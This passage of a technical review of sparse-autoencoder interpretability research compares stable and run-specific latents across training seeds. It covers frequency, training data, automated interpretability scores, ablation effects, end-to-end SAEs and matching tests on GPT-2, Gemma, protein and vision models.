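A larger version had 50,000 groups of eight features, whose frequencies fell off roughly as word frequencies do in natural text. The relation between frequency and agreement was weak with 80 or 160 latents, moderately strong with 1,000 and strong with 10,000. The data and the number of training steps were the same at every size, so agreement depends on how many latents are available for the features at each frequency, as well as on how often a feature occurs in the data. These plots again use the lower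 frequency of each pair, which probably exaggerates the relation.

In a language model, the causal direction is harder to establish because researchers measure the frequency of latents, which is an outcome of training. Suppose a feature is present on 0.4% of tokens. One run may represent it with a single latent, and another with four latents that each cover a quarter of the contexts. Each of the four is then active on only 0.1% of tokens and may have no close counterpart in the first run. The four latents would look rare and run-specific because the feature was divided, even though the feature itself is common. This could easily happen where several sets of directions cover the same subspace.

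Magnitude and frequency are also linked in a TopK SAE. A latent is set to zero on any token where 64 others have larger activations, so weak latents fire less often. A weak latent close to the cutoff may therefore have a low measured frequency even when the feature it represents is common.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a training method from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) that assigns latents to groups with different target frequencies and adapts the encoder biases until each group meets its target. They credit it with improving consistency, which makes it plausible that frequency affects agreement. But the method changes how the whole dictionary trains, so an overall improvement does not show that a particular run-specific latent would start to recur if it were active more often.

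### More data and longer training

If latents are run-specific only because they were trained on too few examples, further training should make them recur. This prediction holds up well early in training. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds on Pythia. Song and colleagues found that agreement rose during training for all seven SAE designs, and was still rising for BatchTopK after about 500 million tokens.

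Agreement does not always increase, however. In Song and colleagues' small synthetic test, the ReLU SAEs' average cosine with the true directions peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, and agreement between runs also rose and then fell.

Ghosh and colleagues measured how much data an SAE needs before its latents match those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. They trained SAEs on smaller random samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B and matched each one to the reference. In the table, "same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same reference latent, and "strict match" means the pair passes Paulo and Belrose's full test for a shared latent.

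| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved much earlier than latent matching did. Ghosh and colleagues judged reconstruction by how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The SAEs trained on 5 million activations were only modestly worse than the reference, and those trained on 25 or 50 million were generally very close to it. Over the same range, the share of strictly matched BatchTopK latents rose from 2% to 29%. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore have a dictionary whose individual directions would still change with more training.

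The experiment does not measure recurrence across seeds, because it matches each small-budget SAE to one reference SAE rather than to another SAE with the same budget. The runs may even have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different. Shared starting weights would raise the similarity, particularly at small budgets, where directions have had less time to move. At 5 million activations, the mean decoder cosine for BatchTopK was 0.45, and some of that similarity could come from shared starting weights.

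It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the variety of the data and how much from the number of updates. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used the same number of optimisation steps for every budget, but also that they used each selected activation only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the number of steps fell with the budget, the small-budget SAEs had both less varied data and far fewer updates.

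Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and trained the same number of seeds at each budget. The share of run-specific latents, which recurred in almost no other runs, fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Because the stable, middle and run-specific shares add up to 100%, the later gains in the stable share must have come mainly from the middle group, the latents that recurred in only some runs.

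The two studies are compatible because Ghosh and colleagues studied the first 50 million activations, when dictionaries are still changing quickly, while the plateau appears after training on many more activations. As the data grow, many directions move closer to their final positions, but a minority of latents continue to differ between runs.

The plateau is strong evidence that a shortage of examples does not explain most run-specific latents. After 1 billion tokens, an average stable latent has been active on about 4.4 million training tokens, if its frequency in training was similar to its frequency in the evaluation text. After 10 billion tokens, an average run-specific latent at 0.18% would have been active on about 18 million, four times as many. If the number of active tokens determined reproducibility, most run-specific latents should have become reproducible by then. Instead, the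 share at 10 billion tokens is close to the 8–10% that Gerasimov and colleagues report for 1 billion. The argument is weaker for the rarest latents, since a latent active on 20 tokens per million would have been active on only 200,000 tokens even after 10 billion.

The convergence theorem of Ghosh and colleagues assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique. The plateau over a tenfold increase in data makes it more likely that one of these assumptions fails for some latents, but it does not show which one.

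### An experiment to separate the explanations

As a first check, researchers could use the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues have already trained with 96 seeds. They could group latents that have the same firing frequency and activation magnitude, then measure how much their reappearance probabilities still vary. A large spread would show that the two properties are not enough to predict recurrence. The evidence would still be correlational, because both properties result from training.

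A causal test would have to change the training data. Researchers could choose about ten run-specific latents from an anchor SAE, mark the tokens on which they are active, and train new sets of seeds under four conditions:

| Condition | Training tokens | Change to the marked tokens | Active examples | Contribution to the loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $N$ | none | 1× | 1× |
| Longer training | $4N$ | none | 4× | 1× |
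| Oversampling | $N$ | four times as common | 4× | about 4× |
| Amplification | $N$ | latent's contribution doubled | 1× | about 4× |

If recurrence depends on the number of active examples, longer training and oversampling should raise the probability of recurrence by similar amounts. If it depends on how common a feature is relative to the others the dictionary has to represent, oversampling should help and longer training should not. If it depends on how much the latent reduces the error, amplification should help about as much as oversampling, because doubling an activation quadruples its effect on the squared error. If none of the changes has an effect, the latents probably vary across seeds for a reason unrelated to frequency, magnitude or amount of training, such as a choice between equivalent bases.

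The experiment would need two controls. Every marked token also activates 63 other latents, so oversampling changes how often those latents fire too. Researchers should therefore repeat the procedure with tokens marked by stable latents. They should also choose the latents with one set of seeds and measure recurrence with another, because latents selected for unusually low recurrence will tend to score higher in a new sample even without oversampling.

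The amplification condition doubles a latent's contribution to real activations, which adds variance along the exact direction that the anchor SAE learned. Other seeds could then find that direction even if the model does not use it. Synthetic data would avoid this problem. The synthetic model of Gerasimov and colleagues gives every feature the same frequency and strength, so differences in frequency or strength cannot explain the low recurrence of the features in the shared plane. Varying frequency and strength separately, for features inside and outside the plane, would show whether a more frequent or stronger feature can become reproducible even when it shares a small subspace with many others.

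## Interpretability scores and the content of explanations

Recurring latents are on average easier to explain than run-specific latents, as we would expect if they are the model's own features. But many run-specific latents also have good explanations, and SAEs can get high interpretability scores even on activations from an untrained model.

### How language models write and score explanations

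A dictionary has too many latents for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model to explain them. Paulo and Belrose used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. For each latent, they gave the model 40 pieces of text, sampled from the latent's whole range of activation strengths, and asked for a short explanation of the pattern.

They then had the same model test the explanation in two ways. In detection scoring, the model uses the explanation to predict which text examples activate the latent. In fuzzing, each example has a highlighted token, and the model predicts whether the latent is active on that token. Both scores are the share of correct answers. With 100 active and 100 inactive sequences per latent, guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the explanations below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

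A vague explanation can do well on detection. Suppose a latent is active on abbreviated country names in court citations, and its explanation is just "legal text". If the inactive sequences are ordinary text, few of them will be legal, so the vague explanation will separate active from inactive sequences almost as well as an exact one. It would help less with fuzzing, because it doesn't indicate which token in a court ruling activates the latent.

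Gerasimov and colleagues used only detection, through SAEBench, a public set of SAE benchmarks. The open model Qwen3-32B both wrote and tested the explanations. It wrote each one from 15 contexts, including the 10 where the latent activated most strongly, and tested it on 14 others. They describe these 14 as two more of the strongest contexts, ten chosen by importance sampling, which favours strong activations, and two random ones.

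A judge that answered "active" every time would be right on at least 12 of the 14 contexts, a score of 0.86, so 0.7 is not a demanding standard. Qwen was evidently not answering this way, since the average for an ordinary TopK SAE was slightly lower, at 0.82. Individual scores are also noisy. If a latent's explanation works 80% of the time, its score would have a standard error of about 0.11 with 14 contexts, compared with 0.03 with the 200 sequences of Paulo and Belrose. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, although each paper can compare its own groups of latents.

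### Scores by recurrence

Paulo and Belrose explained and scored every latent in two of their Pythia SAEs, then grouped the latents by how many of the nine SAEs contained them. Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average. Most latents with a distant partner had low or average scores, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE scored high.

One such latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation has a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned match in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and the match's explanation, about characters embedded in longer and often non-English words, scores 0.56. In a close pair with a cosine similarity of 0.75, both latents respond to percent signs after numbers, and their explanations score 0.95 and 0.97.

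Paulo and Belrose chose distant pairs with a high score in the first SAE and a low score in the second, so the examples show that well-explained run-specific latents exist, but not how common they are. In all three distant pairs in their table, the latent from the first SAE is for legal text. The first SAE may have split legal text among several latents while the second split it differently, but three hand-picked pairs are too few to tell.

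In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents had higher detection scores than run-specific latents. Most of the gap came from perfect scores. The share of latents with perfect scores was about 4.5 times as high among stable latents as among run-specific ones. Stable latents also outnumber run-specific ones by about five to one, so the ratio of counts would be much larger.

The underlying difference may be smaller than a ratio of 4.5 suggests, because a perfect score requires 14 correct answers in a row. If the judge were right on 90% of contexts for stable latents and 81% for run-specific ones, and its errors were independent, 23% of stable latents and 5% of run-specific latents would score perfectly. A gap of nine percentage points in accuracy would therefore produce a ratio of 4.4.

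The number of latents that scored above 0.7 also suggests a moderate difference. The stable group had 6,547 such latents and the run-specific group had 1,020. If Gerasimov and colleagues scored every latent, and the groups had the sizes reported for the main setting, about 77% of stable latents and 64% of run-specific latents passed. The smaller group sizes from their comparison of widths would give 89% and 78%. Either way, most run-specific latents have an explanation that passes this low threshold.

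Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the latents that recurred most often across many runs. Its mean interpretability score was 0.850, against 0.818 for a standard SAE. Selecting latents for recurrence, without using their explanations, therefore seems to have raised interpretability a little.

### What the explanations describe

The explanations of the two groups also differ in content. In GPT-2, explanations of run-specific latents are typically about spelling, such as the letters "wr" at the start of words. Explanations of stable latents are more often about phrases or the role of words in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns, or "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. This fits the finding that run-specific latents tend to have low token entropy.

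Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in the explanations that scored above 0.7 and grouped the latents by reappearance probability.

| Keyword in explanation | Below 0.05 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.95 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
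| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of latents | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

The two right-hand columns are almost identical, so the 0.95 cut-off for stable latents does not mark a change in content. Content changes quickly at low recurrence. Explanations of latents that recur in 5–10% of runs contain "phrase" five times as often as those of latents below 5%, and "substring" about half as often. The second column has only 220 latents, but these differences are well outside its margins of error. Explanations about spelling are most typical of latents that recur in almost no runs.

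An explanation containing "substring" is still a poor way to identify a run-specific latent, because there are many more stable latents. Based on the percentages and group sizes, about 400 run-specific latents and 740 stable ones have "substring" in their explanations.

The filter at 0.7 removes explanations that fit their latents badly, but it may affect recurring and run-specific latents differently. GPT-2 represents many common words as single tokens and splits rarer words into fragments. A latent for the fragment "wr" may be active only where a word is split after those letters. An explanation that mentions words starting with "wr" would then wrongly predict activity on "write", which is a single token, and would score lower as a result. Run-specific latents could therefore score lower partly because word fragments are hard to describe in plain English. In that case, the filter would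 also discard some latents with simple triggers. Gerasimov and colleagues do not give the keyword counts without the filter, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the text of an explanation alone can predict stability. They gave GPT-5 100 labelled explanations, half from each group, without telling it what the labels meant, and asked it to label 100 more. It labelled 88 correctly (95% confidence interval about 80% to 93%). The result comes from one model, one prompt and one SAE, and they call the test a lightweight diagnostic.

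The balanced test set also makes the task easier than it would be in a whole dictionary. If GPT-5 classified all stable and run-specific latents in the main setting with 88% accuracy in each group, only about 58% of the latents it labelled run-specific would be run-specific. Including the 38% of latents that belong to neither group would make the task harder still. The test shows that the two groups differ in what they respond to, but not that explanations of stable latents are more accurate, since GPT-5 never saw the text that activates the latents.

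### High scores from random networks and random directions

A high score shows that a language model can put the pattern of a latent's activity into words, but not that the model under study learned that pattern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues examined this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Gerasimov and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can still yield plausible explanations.

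Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a randomly initialised GPT-2 with the same architecture and SAE settings. The SAEs again had high detection scores, but the share of stable latents collapsed. The scores probably stayed high because a random transformer still passes on information about the token it is processing. Its activations for the word "often" resemble one another because the input is the same, and a latent that responds to them is easy to explain. The explanation correctly describes both the text and the latent, even though the network has learned nothing about adverbs.

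Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, all decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
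- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap could be noise or a small real advantage for full training. SAEs with a frozen decoder can score well because the encoder still learns when to use each random direction. The high score with a frozen encoder is more surprising, and probably comes from the activations themselves. Related tokens have similar activation vectors, so the tokens furthest along almost any direction will often have something in common.

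These SAEs would be almost entirely unstable across seeds, because two frozen decoders keep different random directions, which almost never match in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen version would fail the matching test too. Suppose two latents from different runs start at perpendicular directions $w$ and $w'$, and training moves both as far as the constraint allows towards the same feature $f$, which is perpendicular to both. They end at $0.8w + 0.6f$ and $0.8w' + 0.6f$, and the cosine between these directions is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, about half the usual threshold. So an SAE can have a high average interpretability score even if almost none of its latents are stable.

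The choice of examples contributes to such results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that a latent's top-activating examples can support confident descriptions of random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues' explanations rely heavily on such examples. The survey also reports an audit by Chanin in which automated interpretability had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for a more reliable benchmark that tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a given concept. Small differences in average interpretability between two SAEs are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

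The scores are still useful within a single dictionary. The random controls compare the averages of whole SAEs, and in a trained model a latent with a score of 0.95 is easier to describe than one with 0.55. But the controls show that a good explanation of a latent is not enough to conclude that the model has learned the feature it describes.

### Whether an explanation carries over to another run

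An explanation of a latent in one SAE may not hold for any latent in another, but for stable latents it usually should. Scores depend only on where a latent is active, and Lim and colleagues found that stable latents are active on largely the same tokens as their best matches. The percent-sign pair is an example, as are the close pairs in Song and colleagues' study, which had explanations that GPT-4.1 rated as very similar.

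There is less reason to expect this for run-specific latents. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues expect SAE initialisation and regularisation to determine whether runs agree on individual directions within the subspaces where these latents concentrate. If two runs disagree, an explanation that fits a latent in one may not fit any single latent in the other. The scores from Pythia and GPT-2 do not measure how often that happens. The Supreme Court example shows only that one assigned partner had an unrelated explanation. That partner, with a cosine of 0.10, was left over after the algorithm had made the better matches, so its explanation is not evidence about whether the second SAE covers court citations.

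A better test would use each explanation from one run to predict the activity of every latent in the other run, then of small groups of latents. If one latent fits the explanation despite having a different decoder direction, the cosine test was too strict. If a group of latents fits it together, that is what we would expect if the runs had learned different bases for a shared subspace. If nothing fits, the second SAE lacks a concept that the first one captured. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this last reading when they conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

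Users of a published list of explained latents can treat a high-scoring explanation as a sound claim about the SAE it was written for. To treat it as a claim about the language model, they also need evidence that the concept reappears, in one latent or several, when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

### One property or two tests

Interpretable latents are commonly thought to be more stable across seeds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. The results on Pythia and GPT-2 support this as a tendency, but they do not show whether stability itself makes latents easier to explain, or whether stable latents respond to patterns that are both easy to explain and easy to find again.

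Jedryszek and Crook (2026) separate these possibilities better than the work on text does. Their paper, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, examines SAEs trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure from amino acid sequences. They measured a latent's stability by its average cosine similarity with its partners in two other runs. They measured interpretability with an intruder test, which needs no written explanation. A language model sees four stretches of protein where the latent is active and one where it is not, and must pick out the odd one.

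Of 141 rarely active latents, 17 had a stability of at least 0.5. Nine of these 17 passed the intruder test, compared with eight of the other 124. Stability strongly predicted interpretability in this sample, but Jedryszek and Crook chose this frequency range after an earlier sample had shown no effect.

A simpler measure, the share of a latent's active positions that hold its most common amino acid, did better than stability and requires only one SAE. Twelve of the 17 latents with the highest share passed, compared with nine of the 17 most stable. Adding stability to a model that already used this share did not improve the fit significantly ($p = 0.06$). The language model judge relied mostly on amino acid identity. A rule that used only which amino acids were present picked the intruder in 36% of trials, slightly more often than the judge did.

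Their other test, which did not use a language model as judge, compared how accurately latents detected known biological concepts with how stable those latents were. For each concept and each layer, they took the latent that best detected the concept. The rank correlation between accuracy and stability was 0.51 over all concepts, but only 0.09 to 0.19 among concepts of the same type, so most of the overall correlation came from differences between types. Latents for single amino acids were the most accurate, with a mean F1 score of 0.84, and 56% of them recurred in both other runs. Latents for protein structure scored 0.67 and those for known functions 0.21, and only about 15% of each kind recurred.

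Stability scores were also low for some of the most informative latents. One responds to a histidine in a short motif found in enzymes called kinases, and detected nine of the 23 copies of the motif in the data. Four others respond to sites that bind zinc. All five had a stability between 0.21 and 0.41. Jedryszek and Crook found no sign that these latents shared a subspace across runs. The latents' subspace score was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that detect single amino acids. Five latents are too few for a general conclusion, but the result is a reason not to discard latents only because they fail to recur.

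In the protein model, latents for simple amino acid identity recur, and those that depend on context do not. This is nearly the reverse of GPT-2, where latents for phrases and grammatical roles recur and latents for spelling are typical of the run-specific group. Stability is therefore not a general sign of abstract or meaningful content. The patterns that recur in both models may simply be the common ones, since there are only 20 standard amino acids but very many word fragments.

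Interpretability and stability are best treated as partly independent tests. The random GPT-2 and the frozen SAEs have latents that are easy to explain but would not recur, and some stable latents in the trained GPT-2 scored below 0.7 for interpretability. Passing both tests answers two objections, that a latent's activity has no describable pattern and that its direction depends on the seed. But the two results are not independent evidence, because a common, simple pattern in the text makes both more likely.

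How much the tests overlap in language models is still unknown, but the GPT-2 data could answer this. Gerasimov and colleagues have a detection score, a firing frequency and an explanation for their latents, so they could compare stable and run-specific latents that fire equally often and whose explanations describe the same kind of pattern, such as the start of a word. If the gap in scores disappeared, as it nearly did within concept types in the protein model, the link between stability and interpretability would come mostly from the kinds of pattern each group responds to.

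## Causal relevance to the model

A latent can recur in every run and have an accurate explanation, yet the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the latent's contribution to the activations, run the later layers, and measure what changes. They can check whether removing stable latents damages the model more than removing run-specific ones, or whether removing a latent has the same effect on the model as removing its match from another run.

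### Removing stable and run-specific latents

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two groups by masking latents in their main GPT-2 setting. They computed the activations $z$ as usual, set the entries in a chosen set $M$ to zero, and decoded what remained:

$$\hat{h}^{(-M)} = W_{dec}\,z^{(-M)} + b_{dec}.$$

The masking comes after the SAE has picked its 64 active latents, so no other latent takes the place of a removed one.

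They measured the damage by the explained variance of the masked reconstruction and by how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced the real activation. They repeated both measurements with the masked reconstruction rescaled to its original length, since removing latents tends to shorten the vector and the later layers may react to its length alone.

For each budget $N$, Gerasimov and colleagues compared masking $N$ random stable latents with masking $4N$ random run-specific latents, averaging over ten draws. They masked more run-specific latents because these fire less often. Masking the stable latents lowered explained variance much more than masking the run-specific ones, which lowered it only slightly. The same gap appeared in next-token loss. They conclude that stable latents carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

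### Effect per latent, per activation and per group

Removing four run-specific latents for each stable one more than makes up for their lower firing frequency. At the mean frequencies of 0.44% and 0.18%, 100 stable latents account for 0.44 activations per token and 400 run-specific latents for 0.72, about 1.6 times as many. Matching the two would take only about 2.4 run-specific latents for each stable one. The mismatch biases the test against the researchers' conclusion, yet removing the run-specific latents still did less damage.

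If $4N$ run-specific latents do less damage than $N$ stable ones, the average run-specific latent has less than a quarter of the effect of the average stable latent. Per activation, a run-specific latent has on average less than about 61% of the effect of a stable one. The reported gap is large, so both ratios are probably well below these limits.

The test does not match latents on activation magnitude, which could account for the entire difference per activation. Removing a latent adds roughly the square of its activation to the reconstruction error. If the activations of stable latents were only 28% larger in root mean square, $N$ stable latents would account for as much squared length as $4N$ run-specific ones. Very large activations are more common among stable latents, so magnitude could explain part or all of the gap in explained variance.

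The group totals differ much more, mostly because more stable latents are active on each token. In the main setting, about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable and about 3 are run-specific. Even if every activation had the same effect, the stable group's total effect would be about 13 times as large as the run-specific group's. Stable latents can therefore carry most of the signal even if individual run-specific latents matter a good deal on the few tokens where they fire.

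Removing a rarely active latent would barely change the average next-token loss, even if the latent had a substantial effect where it was active. For example, if removing a latent raises the loss by 0.1 on every token where it is active, and it is active on 0.18% of tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.00018. Measuring the loss only on tokens where the removed latents were active would show whether run-specific latents have weak effects or rare ones.

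Removing several latents at once can also do more damage than the sum of their separate removals. For two latents active on the same token, the joint effect on the squared error includes the term $2z_iz_j\,d_i\cdot d_j$, which is positive if their directions are similar. If both latents have an activation of 1 and almost the same direction, and the SAE otherwise reconstructs the token well, removing one adds about 1 to the error and removing both adds about 4. This matters if run-specific latents represent something only as a group, as they would if they redescribed a shared subspace. A small random sample rarely contains a whole group. The largest mask the test allows, all 1,600 or so run-specific latents, would remove every group, and it would be compared with a mask of about 400 stable latents, or 5% of all stable latents.

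### What squared error leaves out

The explained-variance result is partly circular. An SAE's training loss is the squared reconstruction error, which depends most on directions along which the activations vary a lot and only weakly constrains the others. The loss therefore best determines the directions of latents that greatly reduce this error, making them more likely to recur. Explained variance measures latents by the same error. Gerasimov and colleagues themselves suggest that run-specific latents may lie in directions to which the loss gives little weight.

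The next-token loss is more independent because the later layers need not weight directions by their variance. To a first approximation, removing a latent changes an output by the latent's activation times the output's sensitivity to its direction. If a stable latent has activation 5 and sensitivity 1, and a run-specific latent has activation 1 and sensitivity 5, removing either one changes the output by 5, but the squared error rises by about 25 for the stable latent and about 1 for the run-specific one. The masking results show no sign that run-specific latents commonly affect the output more than their squared error suggests, at least for the average next-token loss on GPT-2.

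### Dictionaries built from pooled latents

Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from only the most recurrent latents in a pool from several runs, and it could replace an ordinary SAE with little loss of reconstruction quality. An SAE built from the least recurrent latents did worse than one that started from random weights and received the same brief training.

Run-specific latents may still be useful within an ordinary dictionary, despite the poor result for the least recurrent latents. They fill a smaller region of activation space than stable latents do, so a dictionary made only of them covers the rest of the space poorly. The training on about two million tokens also lasted only about 240 steps at the usual batch size, which left little time for the directions to move elsewhere.

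A third SAE, built from a random sample of the pool, could provide more evidence on this, but the paper describes its result in two ways. The main text places it between the other two dictionaries, while an appendix reports essentially the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE. Run-specific latents outnumber stable ones in a pool from all 96 runs, because each run contributes its own. If a random sample from such a pool worked as well as an ordinary SAE, a dictionary would need only a modest number of recurrent latents to reconstruct well.

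The researchers also compared the most recurrent dictionary with a standard SAE on SAEBench, the benchmark suite that they used for interpretability scores:

| Benchmark | Standard SAE | Most recurrent latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (detecting a concept from one latent) | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The last two benchmarks come closest to a causal test. Both remove a small set of latents, here 20, and use classifiers that read the activations to check whether the removal affects one concept without disturbing others. Selecting latents for recurrence slightly lowered both scores, so these results give no reason to think that recurrent latents are better targets for such interventions.

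In the run shown, every latent selected for recurrence had a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more before the brief training, and some had lower values afterwards. This drift counts in favour of run-specific latents, but only by the standard of squared error, because the training objective included no term for the model's output.

### SAEs trained for their effect on the output

If latents recur because the model uses them, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output should agree across seeds at least as well as ordinary ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* provides a test. The researchers trained three types of ReLU SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, all with 46,080 latents and an L1 penalty:

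- A local SAE minimises the reconstruction error of the activations, as usual.
- An end-to-end SAE ignores that error. Its output replaces the activation, the rest of GPT-2 runs, and the loss measures how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the original ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
- An end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction adds the squared error between the original and altered activations at all later layers.

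The table compares one SAE of each type, chosen so that the three damage GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Latents that ever activate | Rise in next-token loss | Similar latents from another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 | yes |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 | no |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 | yes |

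The end-to-end SAE needs fewer than half as many active latents as the local one to preserve the same performance. By this measure, its latents matter more to the output, but their directions depend strongly on the seed. A latent can therefore be useful for the model's output and still be specific to one training run.

The likely reason is that the model's output constrains a dictionary less than the activations do. Later layers respond similarly to many different changes in an activation, so many dictionaries lead to the same predictions. The end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations at every later layer much worse than the local SAEs did, which suggests that their reconstructions lead to the same predictions through different computations in the later layers. Adding the downstream reconstruction terms to the loss brought the later activations close to the original ones and restored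 agreement between seeds. High agreement seems to require a loss that ties the SAE to the model's internal activations.

Recurrence under an activation-based loss does not guarantee importance either. The researchers describe a direction of low functional importance that the local SAE represents faithfully and the SAE with downstream reconstruction leaves out. The second SAE also learned a group of latents very different from any in the local SAE. Each recipe gives similar dictionaries across seeds, but the directions included differ partly between the two recipes.

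### Whether a removal carries over to another run

Researchers who treat a stable latent as a unit of the model expect its counterpart in another run to play the same role in the model. Li tested this on two image models: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Both models split an image into patches and compute one vector per patch at every layer. For each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and matched every sampled latent to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

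For each pair, Li removed the latent from all the vectors of one layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's final output. Li then removed the match instead and recorded the change $\delta'$. The output error compares the two, summed over a set of held-out images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the original effect. For example, a match barely passes if removing it changes the output in the same direction but half as much.

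| Setting | Latents per SAE | Active latents per vector | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls. Li matched the same latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations produced one pass in two settings. A latent and its match therefore share something that neither chance nor the covariance of the activations explains.

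The fewest pairs pass at layer 6 of DINOv2, where the SAEs are also the least sparse. An average vector there activates 9% of the dictionary, far more than in the GPT-2 SAEs, and an edit passes through six more layers before the output. Li designed the test on a development setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed. Each setting changes one part of it. Moving to layer 6 lowers the share to 12%, switching to SigLIP barely changes it, and halving the dictionary raises it to 70%. The shares also depend on the tolerance. At layer 6, the share is 7.5% with a limit of 0.1 and 16% with a limit of 0.5.

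The test does not measure how important a latent is, because the output error is relative to the size of the latent's own effect. However, the latents that passed in all four other SAEs tended to reconstruct more variance. They reconstructed more than each of 200 random sets of the same size from the same sample in all five SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6 and four of the five for SigLIP, but in only one of five for the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries.

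### Why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough

Directional similarity was necessary but not sufficient for a pair to pass. Li calls a match strong if its encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose use for a shared latent. No weak match passed in any of the three settings, but 208 of 512 strong matches failed at DINOv2 layer 6, 281 of 1,338 for SigLIP, and 226 of 2,016 in the smaller DINOv2 dictionaries.

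A short calculation explains many of these failures. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the activations of a latent and its match across all image vectors, and let $d$ and $d'$ be their decoder directions, each of length one. The layer error is the same ratio as the output error, but it compares what the two latents add at the edited layer. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac{\sum \lVert z'd' - zd \rVert^2}{\sum z^2} = \frac{\sum z^2 + \sum z'^2 - 2\,(d\cdot d')\sum zz'}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

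Here $c = d\cdot d'$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activation vectors, and $r$ is the norm of the match's activation vector divided by the norm of the latent's own. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. Matching by decoder direction checks only $c$.

For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. For this to be at most 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, the decoder cosine $c$ must also be at least 0.866.

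| Decoder cosine | Smallest possible layer error | Lowest activation cosine that allows an error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.51 | impossible |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | impossible |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 |

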